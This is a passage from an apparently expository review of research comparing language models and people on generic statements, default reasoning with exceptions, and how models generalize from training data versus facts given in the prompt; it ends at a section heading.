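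Leslie's account predicts that people accept a generic more readily when the property is striking. Models identified carrying malaria as more alarming than having a radio, but they were generally no more likely to accept the generic, even when the property was rare. People may not differ much from models here, given the recent evidence that danger has a limited effect on human judgments.

The strongest influence on whether the models accepted a statement was whether they rated it as factually accurate. Abassy and colleagues chose this factor after asking the small models to explain their ratings. In these explanations, the models often described a statement as correct before accepting it, and as inaccurate or too broad before rejecting it. The models' ratings of accuracy and of whether a statement claimed too much also accounted for most of what the four psychological factors explained. For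 example, a model might judge a statement accurate because the property is common or characteristic, and therefore accept the generic.

Accuracy wasn't the same as acceptability, since models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate. But the two questions are so similar that we would expect the answers to be closely related. Abassy and colleagues know of no human ratings of accuracy for these sentences. People might show the same relationship, so the result doesn't establish that models' judgments of acceptability depend more on accuracy than people's do.

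People were nearly neutral about "lions are male" and "ducks are female", while almost every model rejected both as inaccurate. Leslie's theory predicts rejection because she thinks people expect a generic to hold almost universally when the exceptions have a definite property of their own, such as being female. The models' answers fit the theory better than people's answers do, much as GPT-4 sometimes matched the textbook effects better than its human comparison group did.

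Both people and models rejected "engineers are male" more strongly than the formula predicts. The models agreed that most engineers are male but still called the statement inaccurate and too broad. Ryu and colleagues suggested that people may avoid generalizations that create stereotypes, and the models showed this tendency more strongly. The smaller models also rejected "plastic bags suffocate small children", which people and most of the larger models accept. That statement warns of a danger, so the fact that most bags never hurt anyone is not a good reason to reject it.

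### Changing a model's internal state

Correlations between ratings don't show which factors a model uses, so Abassy and colleagues changed the six small models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each factor, they found a direction in which the hidden state tended to move as the model's rating of that factor increased, with the other factors held fixed. They then shifted the hidden state along that direction while the model processed the acceptability question, and measured how its acceptability rating changed.

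They also tried a gentler change, called a swap here. They moved statements with low ratings on a factor to the position of statements with high ratings, without changing the rest of the hidden state, and then did the reverse. The size of a swap depends on real differences between statements, while a push can go well beyond them. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the six models, in points on the scale from −3 to +3. For swaps, it gives the difference between moving statements up and moving them down.

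| Direction | Effect of a push | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.59 to 2.50 | 0.05 to 1.79 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 to 1.82 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Cue validity | 0.30 to 1.81 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Characteristic of the kind | 0.18 to 1.52 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Claims too much | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Striking | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Random | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

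Pushing towards "accurate" made the models rate statements as more acceptable, and pushing towards "claims too much" made them rate statements as less acceptable. The lower ratings are evidence that the directions represent more than a tendency to give high numbers, since that tendency would have raised the ratings in both cases. The swaps suggest that how striking a property was hardly affected the models' answers, which agrees with their written ratings.

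So in these models, information about accuracy, prevalence and cue validity affects the judgment. We can't yet call the process human-like, because nobody has an equivalent measurement for people. The researchers also changed the state at only one point in each model, and they did this only in the small models, not the larger or reasoning ones.

### Is there a quantifier inside a generic?

A language model's word probabilities can also be used to find which quantifier fits a generic best, without asking the model for a judgment. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, put "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and measured how predictable that made the words after the verb. If a model gives "stripes" a probability of 50% after "all tigers have", 40% after "most tigers have" and 10% after "some tigers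 have", then "all" is the best fit. When several words follow the verb, the method averages their surprisal (the negative logarithm of each word's probability).

Three Mistral models were tested on ConGen, a collection of generics, which are statements such as "birds fly". "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the generics, and "some" was the best fit for about 18%. For example, one model favored "all" for "omnivores eat both plants and animals", which is true by definition, and "some" for "berries are toxic to humans but loved by birds". No single quantifier seems to suit all of these generics, even though they have the same grammatical form.

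That leaves open whether the missing quantifier changes with the context, just as the word "that" refers to different things in different conversations. Some philosophers think it does, and Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that generics were more sensitive to context than sentences with an explicit quantifier. In 2026, members of the same team argued instead that generics aren't quantified statements, and that no single quantifier preserves their meaning. Finding the best-fitting quantifier isn't enough to settle the question, because the method always returns one of the words it is offered, even if none of them is right.

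### Do models go from a generic to "all"?

Sello Ralethe and Jan Buys reported in 2022 that language models overgeneralize from generics to universal claims. In 2024, Emily Allaway and colleagues found the same tendency and reported that models also had trouble with exceptions. According to Karczewski, models in the 2024 study often produced universal quantifiers even when the context implied exceptions. He takes this as support for the default theory, reasoning that models reproduce patterns in human language. But models would also learn this pattern if people wrote "all ducks" in a restricted sense, so the results don't show which explanation of the human error is right.

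Abassy and colleagues repeated the best-fit test with their six small models, this time including the plain generic as an option. "All" was the most frequent best fit for every model, at 30% to 42% of the ConGen statements. The plain generic was the best fit for at most 24%, even though people had originally written these sentences without a quantifier. The best fit was generally "all" for the most common properties and "some" for the least common.

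Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suggest that the frequent choice of "all" in their results could be a form of generic overgeneralization. It could also be partly correct, because some generics hold without exception, and they note that separating these cases would require more detailed labels. A model could also assign a high probability to "lay eggs" after "all ducks" but answer no if asked whether all ducks lay eggs.

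The small models sometimes seem to have read a generic as a universal claim and rejected it because of the exceptions. In their explanations, "all" and "implies all" were among the terms that best distinguished rejections from acceptances. A model making this mistake might reject "ducks lay eggs" because drakes don't lay them. People make the opposite mistake when they accept "all ducks lay eggs" as if it were the generic "ducks lay eggs".

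Counting words can't show how often this happened or whether the rejections were correct. Neither team gave its models the simple test used on people, which would mean asking about "ducks lay eggs", "all ducks lay eggs" and "male ducks lay eggs" in separate conversations, then checking how often a model accepts the first two and rejects the third. A model that accepted only the first would be correct, whereas people wrongly accepted the second about half the time.

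## What does a known exception do to a rule?

Learning that penguins don't fly refutes "all birds fly" but leaves the generic "birds fly" acceptable. Anyone who had concluded that a particular penguin flies, knowing only that it was a bird, should withdraw that conclusion. Someone who also gives up "birds fly" has treated the generic as a universal claim, and someone who keeps it but still expects the penguin to fly has ignored the exception.

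### The penguin case

Default reasoning is a form of defeasible reasoning, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, the premises give real support to a conclusion that further information may defeat. The penguin case goes like this:

1. Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird. Nothing suggests that Tweety is unusual, so Tweety probably flies.
2. Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and penguins don't fly. The two rules now give opposite answers.
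3. All penguins are birds, but not all birds are penguins. The rule about penguins is more specific, so it wins, and Tweety probably doesn't fly.

Both original premises are still acceptable at the end, and only the conclusion has changed, which can't happen in a valid deduction.

Counting shows why the more specific rule should override the general one. Suppose an island has 1,000 birds, of which 50 are penguins that can't fly and the other 950 all fly. Someone who knows only that Tweety is one of these birds should be 95% confident that Tweety flies, but if they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should be certain that it doesn't. Being told that Tweety is also a bird adds nothing, because every penguin is a bird.

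Sometimes two rules conflict and neither is more specific. In the standard example, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose 900 of 1,000 Quakers are pacifists, 1,000 of 10,000 Republicans are, and 100 people belong to both groups. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 could be pacifists without changing either total. So the usual answer is that the two rules don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. They can still support other conclusions. If pacifists and non-pacifists both tend to be politically active, Nixon probably was too.

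### What people do with an exception

In 1989, Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 problems of this kind with the answers AI researchers generally accepted. The researchers wanted computers to reason about exceptions as well as people do, but they had relied on their own intuitions about what people conclude. In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993), Elio and Pelletier tested 80 psychology students on some of the problems.

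The simplest problem involves two heavy blocks, A and B. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, but A isn't. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, because A being an exception is no reason to think B is one too. The students read everyday versions. In one, electric drills normally go in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the students are asked where the Black & Decker drill is.

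Across four such problems, the students applied the rule 58.5% of the time. They expected the second object to be like the exception 10% of the time, said they couldn't tell 17.6% of the time, and gave some other answer the rest of the time. They applied the rule most often (76%) when the story said only that the first object wasn't in its usual place, and least often (45%) when it said where the first object was and listed things the two objects had in common.

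Half the students said what a robot should conclude. On two of the four problems, they chose "can't tell" for the robot more often than other students chose it for themselves, so people may want a machine to be more cautious than they are.

A second study, *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (Elio and Pelletier, 1996), examined which similarities to a known exception matter. In one story, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a reading room in the Department of Medicine. The 69 participants had to say where another journal, *Drug Developments*, was. One group learned nothing else. Another read that both journals were Canadian monthlies with light-blue covers. A third read that both were expensive, that copies had gone missing, and that medical students used them every day.

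| What the two objects shared | Applied the rule | Expected another exception | Couldn't tell | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing mentioned | 70% | 12% | 7% | 11% |
| Superficial features | 54% | 18% | 3% | 25% |
| Features that could explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 21% | 15% |

The people in the last group may have been reasoning correctly. If the library moved *Cardiac News* because copies kept disappearing, it may well have moved *Drug Developments* too. The accepted answer to the block problem assumes that exceptions are unrelated, which is reasonable for blocks but often wrong elsewhere. A model that always gives the accepted answer would be less like people and sometimes less sensible.

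In pilot work for the 1993 study, people mostly handled layered exceptions as the theories prescribe. When told that animals normally don't fly, birds normally do, and ostriches don't, about 90% concluded that other birds fly. Only 53% did when the problem also mentioned that bats fly, although that fact is irrelevant to whether birds fly. This odd result didn't recur in the 1996 study, in which 64 people read disguised versions of the problem. For natural kinds such as trees and snakes, 72% gave the accepted answer without the equivalent of bats and 69% with it.

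The results for the Quaker problem conflicted more clearly with the theories. Half the people in the pilot work judged Republican Quakers to be either pacifists or hawks, and they were evenly divided between the two.

### When a mere possibility is enough

People also withdraw conclusions from rules that look strict. The classic demonstration is Byrne's *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989). According to *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020), one group read that a woman would study late in the library if she had an essay to finish, and that she had one. Of this group, 96% concluded that she would study late.

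Another group also read "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library." *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* reports that only 38% of this group drew the conclusion. The extra sentence mentioned a way the plan could fail, but nobody had said that the library was closed.

The effect of the extra sentence depended on its content. A third group read that she would also study late if she had a textbook to read. This gives another reason to go to the library rather than another condition for going, and it didn't stop people from concluding that she would study late. It did make them less likely to infer, mistakenly, that she had an essay from the fact that she was studying late. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) reports that 13% made that inference.

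Taken literally, the sentence about the library's hours doesn't affect the conclusion, which still follows from the first two premises. But people may have read it as correcting the rule to "if she has an essay *and* the library is open", in which case they were right to hesitate. Either way, they treated an "if" rule much as they treat "birds fly", as something that holds unless circumstances are unusual.

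### Early tests on language models

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open-weight models, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, would still accept a generic such as "Birds fly" after learning of an exception. In each conversation, the model had apparently already answered yes when asked whether the generic was true. The researchers then added an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or something irrelevant, such as a fact about hoes, and asked again.

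One dataset contained everyday generics, and the researchers kept only those the model accepted. The other had 260 pairs of sentences about a blank property, such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P". Agreement started at 100% in both.

| Sentence added | Agreement with everyday generics | Agreement with "property P" generics |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | fell for all seven models | fell for all seven, to 0% for four |
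| Supporting example | fell for all seven, but stayed fairly high | above 90% for three models, below 10% for Mixtral |
| Irrelevant sentence | below 50% for four models | below 20% for five models |

The supporting examples and irrelevant sentences were controls, and they show that much of the drop in agreement after an exception was not a response to counterevidence. Agreement also fell after irrelevant sentences, though a fact about hoes is no reason to stop believing that birds fly. Perhaps the models took the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. This would also explain why agreement with generics they had initially rejected rose after exceptions and irrelevant sentences, and not only after supporting examples, as it should.

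OpenHermes, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training that included computer code, was the steadiest model. In both datasets, its agreement stayed above 85% after irrelevant sentences.

Leidinger and colleagues describe the drop after exceptions as matching human reasoning. This seems to conflict with their own account, in which people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a strictly logical reasoner would reject it. People withdraw the conclusion that the individual penguin flies, which this experiment didn't ask about. The drop is therefore better described as a failure for everyday generics. It is easier to defend for "property P", because nobody knows independently that birds have property P, so learning that eagles lack it is a real reason for doubt.

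### Twenty patterns and 28 models

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked about individuals. They tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of reasoning, including the Tweety, penguin, Nixon and blocks examples. Each pattern had 20 questions about familiar things and 20 matching ones about invented kinds, such as "zarpies". The models answered yes or no, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers scored the answers against expert opinion on the 15 least controversial patterns.

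Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 96%, and five other models scored above 90%. Models gave similar answers about familiar and invented kinds, so the high scores don't seem to come from memorized facts about familiar kinds such as penguins.

The models were most reliable when the exception was explicit. Given that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, the 28 models correctly declined, 87% of the time on average, to infer that Tweety flies. On the simplest block problem, average accuracy was only 59%, although most of the larger and newer models did well. Elio and Pelletier's students applied the rule about 69% of the time on that problem, but they weren't choosing between yes and no. On the Nixon problem, the Claude models were right more than 80% of the time, while GPT-4 models ranged from below chance to 100%. A model that never draws a conclusion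 about Nixon agrees with the experts but differs from about half of the people in the pilot study.

Asking models to reason step by step often made them worse:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 97% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78% | 37% |
| Code Llama 34B | 6% | 69% |

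The 18 models that scored above 75% when answering directly lost an average of 11 points with reasoning. This average overstates the harm, partly because three older models account for over half of the total loss. Each of them lost more than 30 points, while the other 15 lost about 6 on average. Models selected for scoring well without reasoning also had more room to fall than to rise. The ten weaker models gained about 9 points on average.

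Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers to find out why they were wrong. Sometimes the model treated the generic as a universal claim, so that any exception refuted it. Sometimes it required a conclusion to follow with certainty, or rejected a generic because it might not be true of enough cases. In other answers, the steps were sensible but the conclusion contradicted them.

### Probable or certain?

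Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked the same questions in three ways to study the first two mistakes. To "defeasibly infer" something is to draw a reasonable conclusion that might turn out wrong. A conclusion "deductively follows" if the premises guarantee it. The scores are averages over the 28 models.

| Question about Chuck the cat | Right answer | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats are cute." Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | yes | 80.5% |
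| "Cats are cute." Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | no | 25.1% |
| "All cats are cute." Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | yes | 74.8% |

About three quarters of the time, models answered that a rule with exceptions guarantees a conclusion about an individual. The models that did better on the first question also tended to do worse on the second. They may have treated "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or failed to distinguish a reasonable conclusion from a guaranteed one. Some may have leaned towards answering yes, though they usually answered no when the premises stated that Tweety doesn't fly.

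Either mistake could matter in practice, because it treats a probable conclusion as certain. But it's unclear whether people would avoid it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken didn't ask people these questions, and many people without training in logic might also say it follows that Chuck is cute.

### Newer models and changing conclusions

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models change their answers as they receive new information. A computer program generated 900 conversations about invented things, such as a tool called a Kitylu. After each new fact, the model had to say whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. The program also worked out the correct answers, letting more specific rules override more general ones and answering "unknown" when two conflicting rules were equally specific.

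Some conversations used hierarchies of kinds, such as animals, birds and penguins. Others used chains of defaults, such as "red objects are generally cubic" followed by a rule about cubic objects. The nine models included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which are no longer OpenAI's latest.

In the chains, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when it had been answering yes and a new fact supported that answer. When the new fact defeated the conclusion, it was right only 3.5% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, by which they mean a reluctance to accept contrary evidence rather than a preference for confirming tests. In the hierarchies, which are closer to the penguin case, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of fact shrank to 25 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and almost disappeared for GPT-5-mini.

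The models also had to label each new fact in the chains as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labeled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening it, but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. It may have understood the exceptions without acting on them, but the labels are uncertain evidence of understanding because they depended on the order of the questions. When Gemma 4 31B had to label the fact before answering, its accuracy on these labels fell from 97% to 26%.

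The scoring of the chains is also debatable. Suppose red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects generally don't roll. If we then learn that a certain red object isn't cubic, we lose our reason to think it doesn't roll, but we gain no reason to think it does. "Unknown" would be a sensible answer, but the scoring treats a broken chain as defeating the conclusion. GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only 2% of the conversations where the right answer changed, so it did revise its answers, though often not when or how the scoring required.

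Reasoning at length nearly closed Qwen3-32B's gap in the chains, from 67 points without its reasoning mode to less than 1 point with it. This doesn't contradict the losses that Kirkpatrick and Sterken found, because they mostly asked older chat models to explain short inferences, while Qwen3 has a built-in reasoning mode and had to keep track of many facts. No people took this test, so it can't show whether they would have revised their conclusions more readily.

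### Working out which cases are exceptions

In all these tests, somebody tells the model what the exceptions are. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the harder task of describing the exceptions themselves. Each of the 600 problems contained several "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects and a default that some objects broke. The model had to write one logical rule that identified the exceptions in every world.

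A rule that makes everything an exception always works, but its default then applies to nothing. For example, "birds fly, except for birds" accounts for penguins but doesn't predict that any bird flies. Batzoglou therefore counted how many more exceptions a model allowed than the minimum needed. Among the models whose rules usually worked, the strongest allowed about 1 to 1.5 extra exceptions per world. Even a perfect rule might allow some extras, because the minimum was calculated separately for each world.

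The rules did worse on new worlds. In two versions of the task, the number of extra exceptions roughly doubled. In the third, some facts were missing and the rule had to work whatever they turned out to be. Many rules that had worked on the original worlds in this version failed on new ones. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum on the original worlds, but it used very long rules that often failed on new ones. It may have been partly listing individual cases instead of finding what the exceptions had in common.

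## Where do a model's generalizations come from?

A list of individual cases can produce the same answers as a rule that captures what the cases have in common. With ordinary categories, for example, a model that extends a property from robins to sparrows may have grouped the two birds by the properties they share, or it may be relying on particular sentences it has read about them. We can't tell which from its answers alone, because the training text contains too much about real birds for anyone to track.

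In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) took models partway through training and taught them about eight invented categories. Because the categories were invented, the researchers knew every fact the models had seen about them.

### A family tree that no sentence mentions

The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers arranged eight invented things, with names like "bisder" and "ruper", in a family tree. It had four pairs of siblings, and two pairs made up each half of the tree.
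2. They gave each thing six properties. Siblings had all six in common, things in the same half of the tree had at least four in common, and all eight things shared two.
3. They put these facts into sentences such as "It is known that bisder gruffles deakly", using 30 sentence patterns. No sentence mentioned the pairs, the halves or the tree.
4. They gave bisder an extra property, "chubbles bragely", and left it out of every sentence about its sibling, ruper. Each of the six things outside this pair got an extra property of its own.
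5. They mixed the sentences into the models' ordinary training text for 5,000 steps, where they made up about 2% to 4% of the text.
6. They measured how strongly the models expected ruper to have bisder's extra property, compared with the extra properties of the other six.

The models were versions of Pythia, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and of OLMo 2, with 1 billion or 7 billion. All of them had learned only to predict the next word. The researchers summarized the result of step 6 as the induction advantage:

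induction advantage = log p(bisder's extra property | ruper) − average log p(another thing's extra property | ruper)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a property in a sentence about ruper. The researchers averaged the result over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which the models hadn't seen in training. Suppose a model gives bisder's property a probability of 8% and each of the other six 2%. The advantage is then ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.4. An advantage of zero means the model doesn't favor the sibling's property. No training sentence linked ruper to any of the seven properties, so a positive advantage can't come from a memorized fact about ruper.

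The property spread along the hidden tree. Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B were most confident of the facts in their training text, less confident that ruper had its sibling's property, and least confident that it had a more distant relative's. When the researchers removed the shared properties, leaving no clue about which things belonged together, the advantage for closer relatives disappeared. It also faded within a few hundred training steps once the invented sentences stopped.

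The researchers then looked for the tree in the models' hidden states, using a program that repeatedly pairs the most similar items. The program reconstructed the tree perfectly from OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly from Pythia 160M. It always produces a tree of this shape, so the evidence is which items it paired. Before the models learned the invented facts, it paired the wrong items.

This fits an older theory about neural networks, in which things that share many properties come to have similar internal states. Training that links a new property to bisder would then partly link it to ruper too, much as in Sloman's feature-based model. But the researchers observed these states without changing them, so they didn't show that the similarity causes the transfer. They also tested only inferences from one thing to another, like robins to sparrows, and never a conclusion about all eight things.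 A model that makes such inferences might still reject a conclusion about all birds.

### What a model already knows

Models that had more ordinary training before the invented things were introduced generally developed a larger induction advantage, even though the earlier text was unrelated to those things. Sobotka and colleagues compare this with children, who generalize more systematically as they learn more about categories.

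Psychologists disagree about how children generalize. *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* describes two views. One is that children, like adults, first work out which things belong to the same category and then draw a conclusion. The other is that they generalize automatically from overall similarity. Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, tested both views on children aged three to five and found that neither fit completely. Similar appearance influenced the youngest children, but no age group preferred a look-alike to a different-looking member of the same category.

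Earlier knowledge can help very young children too. In *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*, two-year-olds learned a new word more easily if they already knew many words from the same category, even when the researchers controlled for what the children could perceive. The resemblance to the models is loose, however, because children can see and handle things, while these models had only text. The models' earlier training may also have helped by improving their general command of language.

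### From a category to its members

Siblings in the invented tree share a category and also the most properties, so the experiment can't show whether the models relied on category membership or on similarity. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) separated the two by studying inference in the opposite direction, from a category to its members.

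Sloman found in 1998 that people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds.

Rodriguez and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The questions used 4,032 pairs of nouns, half of which consisted of a category and one of its members. In the other half, the second noun was outside the category, and the researchers chose equal numbers of similar and dissimilar nouns. One measure of similarity came from people's choices of the odd one out among three things. On that measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), so a model that relied only on similarity would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins.

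The models gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the model and the measure used to choose the outsiders. On average, they leaned towards yes for members, including atypical ones, and usually towards no for outsiders. But they were more inclined to say yes when the two nouns were similar, whether or not the second was a member. Llama 3 8B leaned towards yes for the outsiders that were most similar by the odd-one-out measure.

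Doubting that penguins are daxable isn't clearly a mistake, because "birds are daxable" is a generic and penguins could be exceptions. It is also unclear how closely the models match people here, because Sloman never asked about animals that aren't birds, such as bats.

### Copying part of a hidden state

To find out how models make these judgments, Rodriguez and colleagues copied part of a model's hidden state from one question into another. Suppose a model is told that birds are daxable, and correctly answers yes when asked whether robins are and no when asked whether orchids are. If part of its hidden state records whether the second noun is a kind of the first, copying that part from the robin question into the orchid question should change the orchid answer from no to yes.

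The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that learns from examples which part of the hidden state to copy. They trained it on 3,000 questions, then counted how often copying that part produced the predicted answer on new questions. At the best position in each model, the success rate was 80% to 90%. The method did worse when they replaced "yes" and "no" with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view", so it wasn't just learning to force any answer they wanted.

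They then tested the copied part on harder questions, about members that don't resemble their category and nonmembers that do. With the odd-one-out measure, success fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. With a measure based on how words are used in text, it fell only 3 to 5 points. So the part of the state that carries information about membership also seems to carry information about similarity. Some drop was to be expected, because many of the models' ordinary mistakes also involved pairs like these.

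As with the earlier work that shifted models' hidden states to change their ratings of generics, nobody has an equivalent measurement for people.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in training

Most comparisons with people put the premises in the prompt, whereas the invented tree was part of the training text. Sobotka and colleagues also combined both approaches by training two 1-billion-parameter models on the shared properties only, then giving the extra properties in the prompt. The models extended the new property to the sibling, so the grouping they had learned in training guided how they used new information.

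Next, the researchers wrote prompts that implied a different tree, in which bisder's closest relative was a third thing instead of ruper. As the researchers repeated the new facts in the prompt, the models came to favor the third thing. Further training changed the grouping less effectively. Models trained on one tree and then another lost the first, but they learned the second less well than models never trained on the first.

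A direct comparison also favored the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of material. They tested several kinds of inference:

- **Reversals.** The model learned sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and had to choose the name that went with a description. It was almost always right with the sentences in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.
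- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than guessing, but the prompt worked much better.
- **Members of a new category.** The only fact about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. This was hard either way, and the prompt hardly helped.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly succeeded on syllogisms because word associations can lead to the right answer. A model trained on many sentences that pair "all troff" with "glon" and "all glon" with "yomp" may assign a high probability to "all troff are yomp" without inferring it from the premises. With "some", the same kind of association leads to wrong answers. For example, some dogs are pets and some pets are cats, but no dogs are cats.

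### Why the two can differ

Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes a model more likely to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". It doesn't directly train the model to answer "Plato" when asked who taught Aristotle. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it to answer both who taught Aristotle and whom Plato taught.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on small models trained from scratch. The models could recall the original facts and could reverse facts that appeared in the prompt, but they almost never reversed a fact they knew only from training. When the researchers put the relevant training sentence back into the prompt, the models could reverse it, but they needed to have seen statements and their reverses together in training. Models that hadn't seen such pairs got only about 12% right, even with the sentence in the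 prompt.

Ordinary training did much better when the model could use associations to guess the answer. For example, a model that has learned that other birds have wings can guess that eagles do. This helps explain why the invented property spread from bisder to ruper without help from a prompt. The two had so much in common that association was enough, whereas reversing a sentence requires using it in a new way.

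A model may also fail to generalize from facts because of where it stores them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models pairs of facts, such as which gene is expressed in embryos and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts, but could combine two of them only 5% to 18% of the time. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers suspected that the facts were stored in layers where the later steps of reasoning couldn't use them. Copying the model's representation of the first item from one layer to another raised the success rate to between 18% and 54%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best.

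The two kinds of learning can also interfere. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that in a simple two-layer model, a memorized association weakens the training signal for learning to use the prompt. Once the model can predict the next word from memory, using the prompt improves its predictions less.

### When training spreads too far

Models can also generalize too readily from their training. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models where invented people lived, and a second fact about one in five of those people. In one version, people in Paris spoke French, while other versions paired the facts arbitrarily, for example linking a person's country to the programming language they used.

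The models extended both real and arbitrary links between two facts to people for whom they had seen only the first fact. They did this most reliably for real links between cities and languages, but they also learned most of the arbitrary links, sometimes from only four people per group. A model that learns that several people in France write code in Java may therefore conclude that Raul, who lives there, does too. Even the link between Paris and French has exceptions, so a model should treat it as a default, not a universal claim.

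Training a model on one subject can change how it behaves on very different ones. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as though it were living in the 19th century in other contexts too.

Models don't always generalize better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages whose grammar determines which strings of symbols are allowed. They gave 18 models the same example strings through fine-tuning and in the prompt, then checked whether the models assigned higher probability to allowed strings than to forbidden ones. Fine-tuning worked better for new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally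 well on other languages. Ghosh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements partly to unfair comparisons, such as different numbers of examples or too little fine-tuning. The task also matters, as fine-tuning seems well suited to learning a pattern that runs through many examples, and the prompt to working out what follows from a particular statement.

### Do larger models generalize less?

The most surprising result from the invented tree was that larger models had a smaller induction advantage when all the models were given the same invented sentences. The advantage was largest in the smallest version of each family, Pythia 70M and OLMo 2 1B.

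Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize each fact so quickly that grouping the things helps them little, while for smaller models it is easier to store what a group has in common. The larger Pythia models did memorize the facts faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps. But the fact that both changed with size doesn't establish that memorizing held back generalization. Each model also kept its original learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, so size may not have been the only difference.

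*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) supports the first half of this explanation, as it also found that larger models memorized more when facts appeared equally often. The second half is less certain, because memorizing can help with some kinds of generalization. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model memorize 100 facts about authors, with a meaningless symbol in place of words like "wrote". They then briefly trained it on half of the facts, phrased as a normal question, and tested it on all 100 with new wordings. After 6 rounds of memorizing, the model could already recall every fact, and it answered 89% of the reworded questions correctly. With 20 rounds, it answered 98% correctly. This doesn't refute the explanation, because rewording a known fact is easier than extending it to something new, but it shows that memorizing doesn't always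 hinder generalizing.

Larger models can also learn patterns that smaller ones miss. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. The experiments suggest that small models keep overwriting what they learn about rare material as they train on common material. The invented tree was small, and every batch of training text included facts about it. Bigger models might have the advantage with a large tree that the text seldom mentioned.

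So the result doesn't mean that frontier models are bad at generalizing from their training. Developers usually give larger models more data, and nobody has tested how the induction advantage changes when size and data grow together. The largest model in the experiment had 7 billion parameters, and the tree had no exceptions, unlike most real categories. Frontier models also go through later stages of training, including the human feedback that may discourage them from generalizing to "all". Many of them reason at length before answering, which may let them write out a memorized fact and then use it as flexibly as one in the prompt. Repeating the experiment on a frontier model requires control over its training text, so in most cases only the company that builds the model could do it.

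## When can a model's judgment about rules and exceptions be relied on?

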